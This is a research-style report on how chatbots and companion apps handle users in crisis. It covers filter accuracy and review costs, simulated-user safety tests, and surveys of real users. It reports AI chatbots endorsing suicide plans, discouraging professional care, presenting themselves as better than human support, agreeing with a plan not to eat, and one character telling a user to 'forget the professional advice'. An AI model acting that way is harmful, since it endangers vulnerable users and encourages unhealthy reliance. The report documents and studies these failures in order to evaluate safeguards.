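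Detections can also rise because the company makes its filter more sensitive, which usually brings more false alarms. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the health company Verily tested their own filter and a general moderation tool from OpenAI on two sets of messages. The next table applies their results to the service with one million users, treating rates per message as if they were rates per user.

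| Filter | Test messages | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Verily's own | 99.0% | 0.8% | 15 | 8,000 | 16% |
| Verily | Nvidia's | 98.2% | 14.1% | 27 | 141,000 | 1% |
| OpenAI | Verily's own | 41.9% | 0.1% | 872 | 1,000 | 39% |
| OpenAI | Nvidia's | 88.2% | 10.1% | 177 | 101,000 | 1% |

The false alarm rate depended far more on the messages than on the filter. The harmless messages in Verily's set were about topics such as appointments and insurance, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. Two clinicians labelling that set agreed almost perfectly. A companion app's harmless messages include tragic romances and horror stories, so its false alarm rate might be closer to the rate on Nvidia's set. OpenAI's tool did badly on Verily's messages partly because some covered problems it was not built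 to find, such as neglect. It caught 67.5% of the messages about suicide.

### What this means for human reviewers

In the original example, the service with one million users produces 11,335 alarms a week. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm and can read for 30 hours a week, the company needs 32 reviewers. It would need 95 with three million users and about 25,000 with 800 million.

At $30 an hour, the review would cost around 12 cents a month for each weekly user, a heavy expense for a company like Character.AI, which took in 44 cents per monthly user in August 2026. Nearly all of the money would be spent on reading false alarms. Better detection would add little to the cost. In the service with three million users, finding 300 more people at risk takes 25 extra hours. Reducing false alarms would affect the cost much more. If their rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the service with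 one million users would need only seven reviewers, and more than half of the alarms would be real.

Whether a human needs to review an alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Anthropic's banner only briefly annoys a user who doesn't need it, so the company can show it automatically. An alert to a parent is more serious. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), staff check every chat that its system flags before the company contacts a supervising parent, and they send the alert if the teenager's intent is unclear. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about adults and teenagers at imminent risk, where a mistake could do serious damage. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports concerns that emergency intervention can be dangerous for minorities at higher risk of police violence, and that some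 people avoid helplines for fear of being held in a psychiatric ward.

A sensible company would therefore set a different threshold for each response, with a low one for showing a helpline number and a very high one for calling the police. That reduces the reviewers' work while still offering help to people who might need it. A crisis can also pass or worsen while an alarm waits for review. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small team that could not keep up.

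### What else changes as a service grows

The example holds the share of users at risk and the detection rate constant, but growth will probably change both because new users differ from early ones.

Many users write in languages other than English. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that has become more global and diverse. Nelson and colleagues tested their filter only in English. Saltz and Leibowicz say their guidance leans toward English and the United States, although 73% of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries. Suppose a fifth of the million users write in languages where the detection rate is 60% instead of 90%. Missed cases would rise from 150 to 240 a week, and half of the 240 would be in that fifth. The company would see only that its average detection rate had fallen to 84%.

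A popular service also attracts younger users, and adolescents struggle disproportionately with self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Identifying them lets a company use a more sensitive filter for them alone. Since August 2026, OpenAI has moved anyone it estimates to be under 18 into a separate version, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This approach fails for teenagers OpenAI mistakes for adults, and Common Sense Media notes that nobody outside the company knows how many there are.

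User-made characters are a problem specific to companion platforms. A company can test one assistant thoroughly, but not millions of characters, each with its own instructions and style of speech. A threat of self-harm may be a line in a story or a real confession that the user finds easier to make in character. Users can also develop a private language with a chatbot over a long relationship. One Ash user had explained a personal code of shapes and colors for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages.

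Heavy users are also more likely to set off false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 messages in a week has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. To wrongly flag only 1% of such users, as in the worked example, the filter could make only one error in 10,000 messages. The chatbot's replies may also get worse in long conversations. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk but in only 86% of longer scenarios. The longer test was stricter in other ways, such as checking whether Claude asked clarifying questions, so length alone may not explain the drop. OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in its own test of long conversations.

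Frequent model changes make it hard to measure how reliably a safeguard detects users at risk. The language model that flagged conversations in the Ash audit found all six at-risk conversations in the random sample, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%. To be 95% confident that a safeguard catches at least 96.7% of cases, a company needs about 90 real cases in a row without a miss. If 0.15% of users are at risk, it would have to examine about 60,000 users to find that many. Chai was deploying more than 100 models a week in early 2025. If a service with one million users deployed 100 models a week and divided its users evenly among them, each model would have about 15 at-risk users that week. A model that missed none of them could still have a true miss rate of 18%.

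### What becomes easier

Large companies also have an advantage in improving their filters because they see more real cases. A service with one million users has about 1,500 a week, compared with 15 for one with 10,000 users. Real messages are valuable because people express distress in ways that test writers don't think of. Slingshot AI trained Ash's classifier on real messages.

Growth spreads fixed costs, such as expert advice and detection systems, over more people. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its 2025 changes, and Meta sought feedback from over 75. If developing a good detection system costs $3 million a year, that is $3 per user for a service with one million users and less than half a cent per user for one with 800 million. The cost per user of human review doesn't fall this way, because more users trigger more alarms. The larger company's advantage is therefore greatest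 in automated detection.

Smaller companies can buy or borrow part of this work, so a lack of scale is a poor excuse for leaving out a safeguard as cheap as directing users to help. Anthropic gets its helpline directory, which covers more than 170 countries, from a specialist provider called ThroughLine. Yet Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when their prompts showed signs of self-harm.

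A company with more users can also discover rare failures sooner, if it looks for them. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations appears about once a day on a service with a million daily conversations, and about once every 100 days on one with 10,000. OpenAI has used AI models to find faulty replies across millions of conversations in several languages, including some faults that users did not seem to notice. But in 2025, when ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users and some began losing touch with reality while using it, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

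### How far the calculation can be trusted

ChatGPT's 0.15% rate may be far too low for companion apps, which invite people to talk about loneliness and love, though it could be too high for apps whose users mostly come for adventure stories. If 1% of the million users were at risk, as in the sample of Ash conversations, the safeguards would miss 1,000 people a week instead of 150. But 48% of the alarms would be real, because the same false alarm rate would produce about the same number of false alarms alongside far more genuine ones. Human review would therefore help more on an app with more vulnerable users, and reviewers would spend a smaller share of their time on false alarms.

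A weekly rate cannot be applied directly to monthly users, because the same people may be at risk in more than one week. Suppose the service with one million weekly users has 1.5 million over four weeks. The monthly share is 0.10% if the same 1,500 people are at risk every week, and 0.40% if they are different people each week, for a total of 6,000. For Character.AI's 12 million monthly users, that range gives 12,000 to 48,000 people, even on the doubtful assumption that they resemble ChatGPT's users. For the same reason, 150 missed cases a week does not necessarily mean 7,800 different people a year.

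Missed cases can also increase without an equal increase in harm. Many people at risk were at risk before they opened the app, and if they had told nobody else, a chatbot that refers nine out of ten of them to help could be an improvement. Most people who show signs of suicidal intent do not go on to die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four in every hundred people at high risk would do so over the next couple of years. A conversation counted as a missed case may still have helped the user. In one of the three cases where Ash offered no crisis resources, the user wrote afterwards that talking had made the urge to self-harm go away.

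The formula can also understate harm, because it assumes that the product doesn't affect the share of users at risk. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) describes how OpenAI's changes to make ChatGPT appeal to more people made it riskier for some of them. If a model update raised the share at risk from 0.15% to 0.18%, the service with one million users would miss 180 people a week instead of 150, even if it gained no users.

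## Safety tests with simulated users in crisis

Companies rarely publish how often their safeguards fail someone in danger, but outsiders can test the apps. Testing with people in a real crisis would be unethical, and human actors are slow and expensive, so researchers use language models to play the users. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Researchers write a persona, a description of an invented person. It covers age, family, troubles, way of speaking and what the person reveals as the conversation goes on.
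2. A language model called the simulator plays the persona. It reads the description and the conversation so far, then writes the next message.
3. The researchers' software sends that message to the live app and returns the reply to the simulator. This repeats for a set number of turns, each consisting of one message and one reply.
4. Another language model, the judge, reads the transcript and labels the replies according to written definitions.

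The simulator uses the same persona with every app, but its messages vary because it responds to what each chatbot writes. Using the live app also tests everything the company has built around the model, including its filters and its standing instructions to the chatbot.

### Eight chatbots and six invented people

The most direct comparison of companion apps with general-purpose chatbots is MIRROR-Eval, a test from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI safety research group FAR.AI. Liao, Lim and colleagues collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each for *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), with ten conversations for each combination of eight chatbots, six personas and two stages of suicidal crisis.

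The personas are a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. Their histories draw on a Singaporean study of people who died by suicide. The persona has suicidal thoughts but no plan in the first stage, ideation, and an explicit plan in the second, planning. Google's Gemma 3 played the personas, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the judge.

The companion chatbots were Replika and three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader") that ran on the same underlying model. The general-purpose chatbots were xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, all in their default mode.

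The judge looked for nine harmful behaviors and flagged each one it found. It also looked for seven protective ones:

- listening without judgment
- arguing against suicidal thoughts
- offering a hopeful way to see the situation
- calming the user
- encouraging contact with other people
- giving crisis resources
- assessing the danger and directing the user to urgent help

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags | Average harmful flags per conversation |
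|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 15.0 |
| Character.AI, bully cheerleader | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

One reply can earn several flags, so a conversation may reach five flags with only two bad replies. Each chatbot had only 120 conversations, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. For example, GPT-5.5 and Claude differ by eight conversations, and Grok and Replika by seven. The gap between the top five rows and the bottom three is far too large to be due to chance.

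Even the two safest chatbots received at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations. Most of the ideation-stage flags for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sells as an assistant, were for presenting itself as a better source of support than other people. Such replies can encourage emotional reliance.

### When suicidal thoughts become a plan

A person with a plan needs a more urgent response than a person with passive thoughts of death. GPT-5.5 and Gemini improved at the planning stage, where the share of GPT-5.5's conversations with five or more flags fell from 23.3% to 10.0%. Grok's share rose from 65% to 100%, and the companion apps also got worse. The next table shows the average number of flags per conversation for each harmful behavior. The companion columns average Replika and the three Character.AI characters, and the last column averages Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude.

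| Harmful behavior | Companions, ideation | Companions, planning | Grok, planning | Other three, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to replace professional care, or discouraging it | 2.0 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Minimizing the crisis or changing the subject | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Affirming hopeless or suicidal beliefs as true | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Presenting the chatbot as better than human support | 2.1 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
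| Glorifying or normalizing suicide | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Endorsing a plan or helping to prepare it | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Giving harmful information or instructions | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Telling the user they are not at risk | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Shaming the user | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All nine | 10.9 | 19.2 | 15.1 | 2.3 |

The most serious behaviors are glorifying suicide, helping with a plan and giving harmful information. At the ideation stage, companion apps almost never helped with a plan or gave harmful information. At the planning stage, 170 of their 240 conversations included at least one of the three behaviors, and about 58 included all three. In one, the widow wrote that she was about to act on her plan, and Replika wished her a peaceful night and said it would be there whenever she needed to talk.

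Character.AI's content filter interrupted one of these conversations at turn 18, after the persona had been describing a plan for most of the preceding turns. The chat resumed at turn 19, and the character went on as before.

Companion apps did even worse at referring users to help. At the ideation stage, 5.4% of companion conversations contained any crisis referral, compared with 82.9% of general-purpose ones. At the planning stage, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%, which means 197 of 240 companion conversations about a suicide plan included no referral. In real conversations, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of 69 cases, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

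However, a referral did not make the rest of the conversation safe. The four general-purpose chatbots omitted a referral in only eight of 240 planning conversations, so Grok gave one in at least 52 of its 60. Yet all 60 of Grok's planning conversations had five or more harmful flags. In one ideation-stage conversation, Grok listed crisis lines and, in the same reply, told the 13-year-old persona she was allowed to wish she could vanish.

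Recognizing a crisis did not reliably prevent harmful replies either. The judge counted a crisis as recognized if the chatbot took at least 60% of the risky messages as seriously as they deserved. Grok met that standard in 85% of its conversations, but about the same share had five or more harmful flags. The Character.AI therapist acknowledged one persona's suicidal thoughts but also mocked him for his drinking and for disappointing his wife. Across the general-purpose chatbots, better recognition was only weakly associated with fewer harmful replies (a correlation of −0.165, which explains about 3% of the variation). A company that measures only whether its chatbot detects a crisis would therefore overestimate how well the chatbot protects people.

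Full recognition on Character.AI fell from 62–88% at the ideation stage, depending on the character, to 17–28% at the planning stage. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because a single missed message about a plan or an attempt rules out full recognition for the whole conversation, and the ideation personas had no plan to mention. Claude also had a lower recognition rate at the planning stage, down from 100% to 76.7%, though it seldom gave harmful replies at either stage.

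The companion apps received more flags than the general-purpose chatbots with every persona at both stages. They did worst with the widow at the planning stage, averaging 29 flags per conversation. With the 13-year-old girl, they averaged 16, compared with about six for the general-purpose chatbots. These conversations took place months after Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s. The test measures how a character treats someone who sounds 13 and doesn't show whether the company's age checks would have kept a real child out.

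### How reliable the judge and the personas are

Six experts consulted by Liao and colleagues, including clinicians and specialists in AI governance, mostly agreed with the definitions of the harmful and protective behaviors. Two rejected the original definition of replacing professional care, which Liao and colleagues then revised. That behavior is the companion apps' most common failure at the planning stage. Leaving it out would lower the companion apps' average from 19.2 flags to 13.4, Grok's from 15.1 to 10.1 and the other three's from 2.3 to 1.8, but the order would stay the same.

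The experts checked the definitions but not how the judge applied them to transcripts. The judge, like GPT-5.5, was an OpenAI model and might have favored it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) checked for this kind of bias in a similar test of nine general-purpose models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behavior, 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10, when Anthropic's models played both the user and the judge. When OpenAI's GPT-5 played both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9, although the ranking of the models held.

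Weilnhammer and colleagues also had 27 clinicians rate individual exchanges. The clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with one another's, so a model judge seems about as reliable as a single clinician. Its ratings are a weak basis for condemning one reply, but a much better one for comparing averages over hundreds of conversations.

The same clinicians found 80% of the exchanges either broadly plausible or like a real conversation. But simulated users differ from real ones in ways that a short exchange won't reveal. The MIRROR-Eval personas always stay for 20 turns, however badly the chatbot responds, while a real user might leave, call a friend or calm down. The personas also adapt to the replies, so if a chatbot goes along with talk of a plan, the persona may say more about it, which gives the chatbot more chances to fail. This could exaggerate differences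 between the apps, though a real user might well react the same way.

The personas are also Singaporean, from a setting where people mix English with Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, a local variety of English. Chatbots trained on little Singlish might be at a disadvantage, because they could miss hints that they would recognize in standard English. But this would hardly explain the worst replies, which elaborated on plans that the chatbot had evidently understood.

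### Trouble other than suicide

A study by Juneja and Lomidze suggests that a test limited to suicidal crises would miss many of Replika's harmful replies. They recorded 1,674 exchanges with the chatbot, using nine personas who had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or belonged to the incel community, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. GPT-5 classified 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful.

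The rate varied widely by subject. It was 0% when depressed personas voiced active suicidal thoughts, and about 6% for passive suicidal thoughts and for self-harm. It ranged from 44% to 63% in the four eating disorder scenarios, and was 56% when personas with post-traumatic stress described drinking to get through the night. Each of these scenarios produced only about 30 replies, so 6% is about two replies, but the difference from the eating disorder scenarios is too large to be due to chance.

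Most of the harm came from chatbots agreeing with the persona. Nine in ten replies supported the persona or echoed what it had said, and only 1.4% refused something or set a limit. Support was harmless when the persona talked about a daughter's hobbies, but 72% of supportive replies were harmful when the persona said it planned to do something risky. For example, Replika promised to help a persona with an eating disorder stick to a plan of not eating.

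Juneja and Lomidze's test and MIRROR-Eval counted different things, which may explain why Replika did well on suicidal thoughts only in the first. At the ideation stage in MIRROR-Eval, most of Replika's flags were for changing the subject, discouraging professional care or presenting itself as better than other people. Juneja and Lomidze had a separate scenario for depressed personas who were withdrawing from others, in which 47% of Replika's replies were harmful. One reply told the persona that it didn't need anyone else. Juneja and Lomidze didn't test personas with an explicit suicide plan, the stage at which Replika did far worse in MIRROR-Eval. Replika's safeguards may respond to plain statements of suicidal thoughts but not to the troubles that often surround them.

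Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI with a boyfriend and a girlfriend character, chosen because they were not written to be cruel. Of the 1,586 replies, 35.7% were harmful, more than double Replika's share.

Neither percentage is exact. Juneja and Lomidze labelled 250 of the Replika exchanges by hand, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 86.8%. If the sample was typical, a judge that labelled every reply harmless would have scored almost as well, at about 85%. The true rate for Replika would be around 2% if all of the judge's errors were false alarms, and around 28% if they were all missed cases. The differences between scenarios are more informative than the overall figure.

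### Five thousand questions for user-made characters

In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested about 200 user-made characters on each of 16 platforms: the 100 most popular and 100 others chosen at random. They asked the characters 5,000 questions from an existing safety test, each in a new chat, rather than simulating users. A specialized model judged the answers. The questions covered 16 subjects, such as fraud, illegal activity, privacy and false beliefs.

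On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. The rate for the safest platform, LoveScape, was about 39%, while every general-purpose model was below 25%. The researchers chose the hardest questions in the set, and the test did not measure how characters treat someone in distress. The researchers also acknowledge that an unpleasant answer from a fictional villain may be what the user wanted, though that is harder to argue when the villain gives usable advice on committing a real crime. Because the general-purpose models were not playing characters, the test cannot show how much safer the platforms' models would be without a role.

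Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make characters less appealing, which would give platforms a reason to avoid such measures. That is plausible, but users may simply prefer dramatic characters. Cruel, manipulative and arrogant characters gave more unsafe answers than humble or diplomatic ones, whatever the platform did to promote them. A simple statistical model could identify the less safe characters fairly well from such traits, and a platform could use one to decide which characters its staff should check first.

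### Conversations of a hundred messages or more

Twenty turns is longer than most safety tests but short for a companion app, where a relationship can last months. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested longer conversations on Character.AI. A researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who disliked taking antidepressants, and exchanged 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular characters, of which four were therapists and one was a psychiatrist.

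At first, the characters warned against stopping medication without a doctor, but two of them later drew up plans for coming off it. The psychiatrist character gave a firm warning at the 56th message but offered to plan the withdrawal at about the 150th.

One of the therapist characters gave inconsistent advice. It urged caution at the 48th message. Around the 64th, it praised the user's bravery in deciding to stop their medication, but at the 68th it again recommended a doctor. It produced its plan near the 97th. When the user said their psychiatrist thought the medication was helping, the character replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

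A MIRROR-Eval conversation lasts 20 turns (40 messages), so it would have ended before stopping medication came up with either character. Short tests can therefore make an app look safer than it is.

This was a small test by consumer advocates, with one researcher, one conversation per character and no general-purpose chatbot for comparison. The researcher kept returning to the idea of stopping, so this persistence may have mattered as much as the length of the conversation. But the result fits other evidence. Hengesbach and Winters quote OpenAI's acknowledgment in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, concerning behavior increased over conversations of at most ten turns, and it rose faster when the simulated user wanted to depend on the chatbot, which is a kind of use that companion apps invite.

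Character.AI displayed a notice that the therapist character was not a licensed professional, but the notice disappeared once the chat began. A line about treating everything as fiction stayed at the bottom of the screen, while one profile described its character as a licensed therapist. Afterwards, the company sent emails saying that the "therapy bot" had sent a new message.

### Size and product category as explanations

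The biggest services don't have the worst results, which suggests that rapid growth alone isn't enough to overwhelm a company's safeguards. ChatGPT has about 80 times as many monthly users as Character.AI and well over a thousand times as many as Replika, yet GPT-5.5 had five or more harmful flags in 16.7% of its conversations, compared with 77% to 93% for the companion chatbots.

Size does not predict safety among character platforms either. Wei and colleagues list monthly visits for all 16, from about 500,000 to more than 100 million. The rank correlation between visits and unsafe answers is only about −0.1. Character.AI, one of the two most visited platforms, was the third safest, and Joyland, with 6.4 million visits, was the least safe.

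If the same share of people on ChatGPT and Character.AI were in a suicidal crisis, and both chatbots performed as they did in MIRROR-Eval, ChatGPT would still have about 16 times as many badly handled conversations in total.

Grok is the main evidence that the problem is not specific to companion apps. xAI sells it as a general-purpose assistant, and although the Grok app also offers animated companions, Liao and colleagues tested its default mode. It did about as badly as Replika by number of flags.

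Grok's failures differed somewhat from those of the companion apps. At the planning stage, it presented itself as better than human support about twice as often as they did. It glorified suicide, helped with plans or gave harmful information 1.3 times per conversation, versus 4.6 for the companion apps. On these most serious behaviors, Grok falls between the companion apps and the safer assistants, but much closer to the assistants.

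In two more tests, Grok did worse than other general-purpose chatbots. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the most concerning behavior in Grok 4, and Grok was an exception to a general pattern of newer models being safer than their predecessors. *DelusionEval* (2026) measured how readily chatbots endorse delusions. Grok 4.20 scored 62.3, where higher is worse, compared with 12.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.2 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 36.7, so OpenAI greatly reduced this problem in later models while ChatGPT's user base kept growing. Such large differences among products of the same kind suggest that a developer's choices matter more than whether it calls its product an assistant or a companion.

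### Training, instructions or product design

Those choices could lie in the model's training, the standing instructions that shape its manner, the filters around it or the app's design. Liao and colleagues say their data cannot separate these causes. The audit of goodbyes had the same limitation.

The three Character.AI characters provide a partial answer because they shared a model but had different instructions. At the ideation stage, the bully shamed the user 4.6 times per conversation and the best friend almost never did. Yet each character had five or more harmful flags in at least 85% of its conversations. The instructions seem to have changed the kind of harm more than the amount, which suggests a cause common to all three, such as the model or the platform's filters. Three characters are too few to be sure, and a character written with safety in mind might have done better.

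Researchers can separate the effects of a model from those of the product built on it by testing the model through both the public app and its API, the direct connection that programmers use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) did this with two OpenAI models. The auditors noted claims of consciousness from GPT-4o in both settings. GPT-5 avoided such claims through the API, and in the app it responded as if it understood that it was a machine. The model seems to have affected this behavior more than the app did.

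Outsiders cannot easily do the same with companion chatbots, because most of the apps have no API. They also have to repeat their tests often, because companies can change a model without announcing it. The MIRROR-Eval results describe the versions that were live in mid-2026.

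## Studies of real users: conversations, surveys and randomised trials

To learn how months of use affect people, researchers have surveyed users, studied conversations that users agreed to share, and run trials that randomly assign people to different chatbots. Tests with simulated users cannot measure these effects, because simulated users cannot grow lonelier or happier.

### How many young people use companion chatbots

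Survey estimates of the share of young people who have used an AI companion range from 8% to 72%. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the research and advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 72% had used a companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 done for eSafety less than a year later, found that only 8% had ever used a companion, while 78% had used an assistant such as ChatGPT. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that 79% had used one or the other, so most children who had tried a companion had also tried an assistant.

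The surveys defined companions differently. In the American survey, Robb and Mann described them to teenagers as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count. In the Australian survey, Herbert and colleagues showed children a list of named products and sorted them by how their makers marketed them. A teenager who tells ChatGPT about a bad day at school has used a companion under the American definition but not the Australian one.

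It is fairer to compare how many children use any chatbot socially. In the American survey, 33% of teenagers used companions for social interaction or relationships, including practicing conversations, emotional support, role-play, friendship and romance. In the Australian survey, 28% of assistant users, or about 22% of all the children, had used an assistant for social reasons, such as chatting about their interests, role-playing or flirting. The gap shrinks from 64 percentage points to 11, so different definitions seem to explain most of the original gap, although the two lists of social uses do not match exactly.

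Age explains little of the gap, because the Australian figure rises only to 10% for children aged 13 to 17. Some of the rest may be error. *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025) reports that Robb was surprised by the 72% and wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ChatGPT in general. The Australian figure could be too low, since eSafety recruited the children through their parents and some children may have hidden what they used. Only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% for assistants.

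For companion apps in the sense used here, 8% is the better estimate. The 72% figure covers a much looser kind of use, and 46% of the American teenagers said they saw companions as a tool or program.

Surveys agree more closely when they ask about emotional support and don't specify the type of product. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) found that about 32% of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. Netsafe (2026), New Zealand's online safety organization, found that 30% of 1,202 young people had used AI for advice or emotional support. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar share among 2,028 UK adults, 33% of whom said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve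 months. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose chatbots, and just 5% used a product designed for companionship.

### How chatbots respond in real conversations

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 47,000 turns of conversation between real people and Character.AI, Replika or GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model. They examined how each chatbot typically responds when a user shows distress, asks for help with a personal struggle or reveals an important belief.

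1. A language model sorted every user message into one of five types: distress about outside events, inner distress, a request for help, a statement of belief, or none of these. It sorted every reply into one of seven types, such as practical advice, a follow-up question, validation of the user's feelings, or a category that combined pushback, boundary-setting and referral to outside help.
2. The researchers measured how often each pairing of message and reply led to each type of next message.
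3. They applied inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behavior to the rewards that would best explain it. If a chatbot usually answers distress with a question, that pairing gets a high reward.
4. From the rewards, they calculated the probability of each type of reply to each type of message.

The inferred rewards describe how a chatbot behaves and do not reveal what its developer trained it to do. Overall, the method predicted replies about as well as counting how often each reply followed each message, and it did better for the rarer kinds of message.

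The services differed most when users described inner distress. GPT-4.1 offered practical advice more often than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) and Replika (by 30 points). Replika mainly asked follow-up questions, which fits the curiosity that Juneja and Lomidze recorded with simulated users. Character.AI had no dominant type of response, though it validated feelings 11 points more often than GPT-4.1. When users asked for help directly, all three mostly gave practical support.

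Despite the 47,000 turns, these comparisons rely on relatively few people and conversations. Users had donated 553 conversations with the two companion apps, but Chu and colleagues kept only 145, from 92 people. They dropped very short conversations and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, which removed four fifths of the Character.AI conversations. The results therefore provide little evidence about ordinary storytelling on that app. More than half of the turns came from 47 Replika conversations, a few of them extremely long. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a separate study in which 110 people chatted once a week, so some of the differences may come from the people and the setting.

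That separate study did follow the same people for four weeks, during which GPT-4.1 became less likely to ask follow-up questions. After a message about inner distress, the chance of one fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points between the first week and the fourth. After a message about outside troubles, it fell by about 20 points. Replies that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere became about 11 points more common after messages about inner distress, but hardly any of these replies challenged what the user had said.

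Chu and colleagues regard this as gradual disengagement from people in distress. They checked that users were not simply sending a different mix of messages by the fourth week. But the chatbot kept a memory of earlier sessions, so it may have had less left to ask. More referrals could also be an improvement if users needed them. The study has no comparable data for Character.AI or Replika, so it cannot show whether companion apps change in the same way.

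The evidence on whether chatbots treat vulnerable people worse is mixed. GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions about outside troubles when users scored high on depression, anxiety and loneliness. Replika asked such users more questions about inner distress and agreed with their beliefs less often. Chu and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because some of the groups were very small.

A larger study of Replika looked only for harm. *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'* (Iyer, 2025) summarizes its analysis of 35,290 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. Harassment and violence, including unwanted sexual advances, made up 34.3% of the harmful cases. Relationship harms such as manipulation and controlling behavior made up 25.9%, and encouragement of substance abuse or self-harm made up 7.4%. The six categories add up to 100%, so these percentages do not show how common harm is.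 Most of the harmful cases did not involve self-harm, which fits what Juneja and Lomidze found with simulated users.

### Wellbeing among Character.AI users

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with their chatbots in their own words.

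People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing, on a measure that combined life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and a sense of belonging. The coefficient was −0.48, about the same as for being single (−0.47). The pattern also held when the researchers identified companionship use from users' descriptions or from their chats.

By contrast, wellbeing was 0.27 higher for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use, though not among the smaller group who donated chats. The intensity score partly measures enthusiasm, because it includes emotional connection and how far chatbots are part of daily life, as well as time spent and the number of chatbots used.

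Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap in wellbeing between companionship users and others was wider among intensive users. In their model, wellbeing was 0.30 higher for each standard deviation of intensity among people with other main purposes. Among companionship users, that increase was 0.31 smaller, which leaves almost zero, so intensive companionship users were about as well off as light ones.

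None of this shows what caused what. In an invented example, lonely people score 8 out of 10 for loneliness and everyone else scores 3. Only the lonely people use a companion, and it lowers their score to 7. A survey would find that users score 7 and non-users score 3, although the companion helped every user. It would find the same gap if the users had started at 3 and the companion had raised their score to 7. A third factor, such as an illness that keeps someone at home, could also cause both the loneliness and the use.

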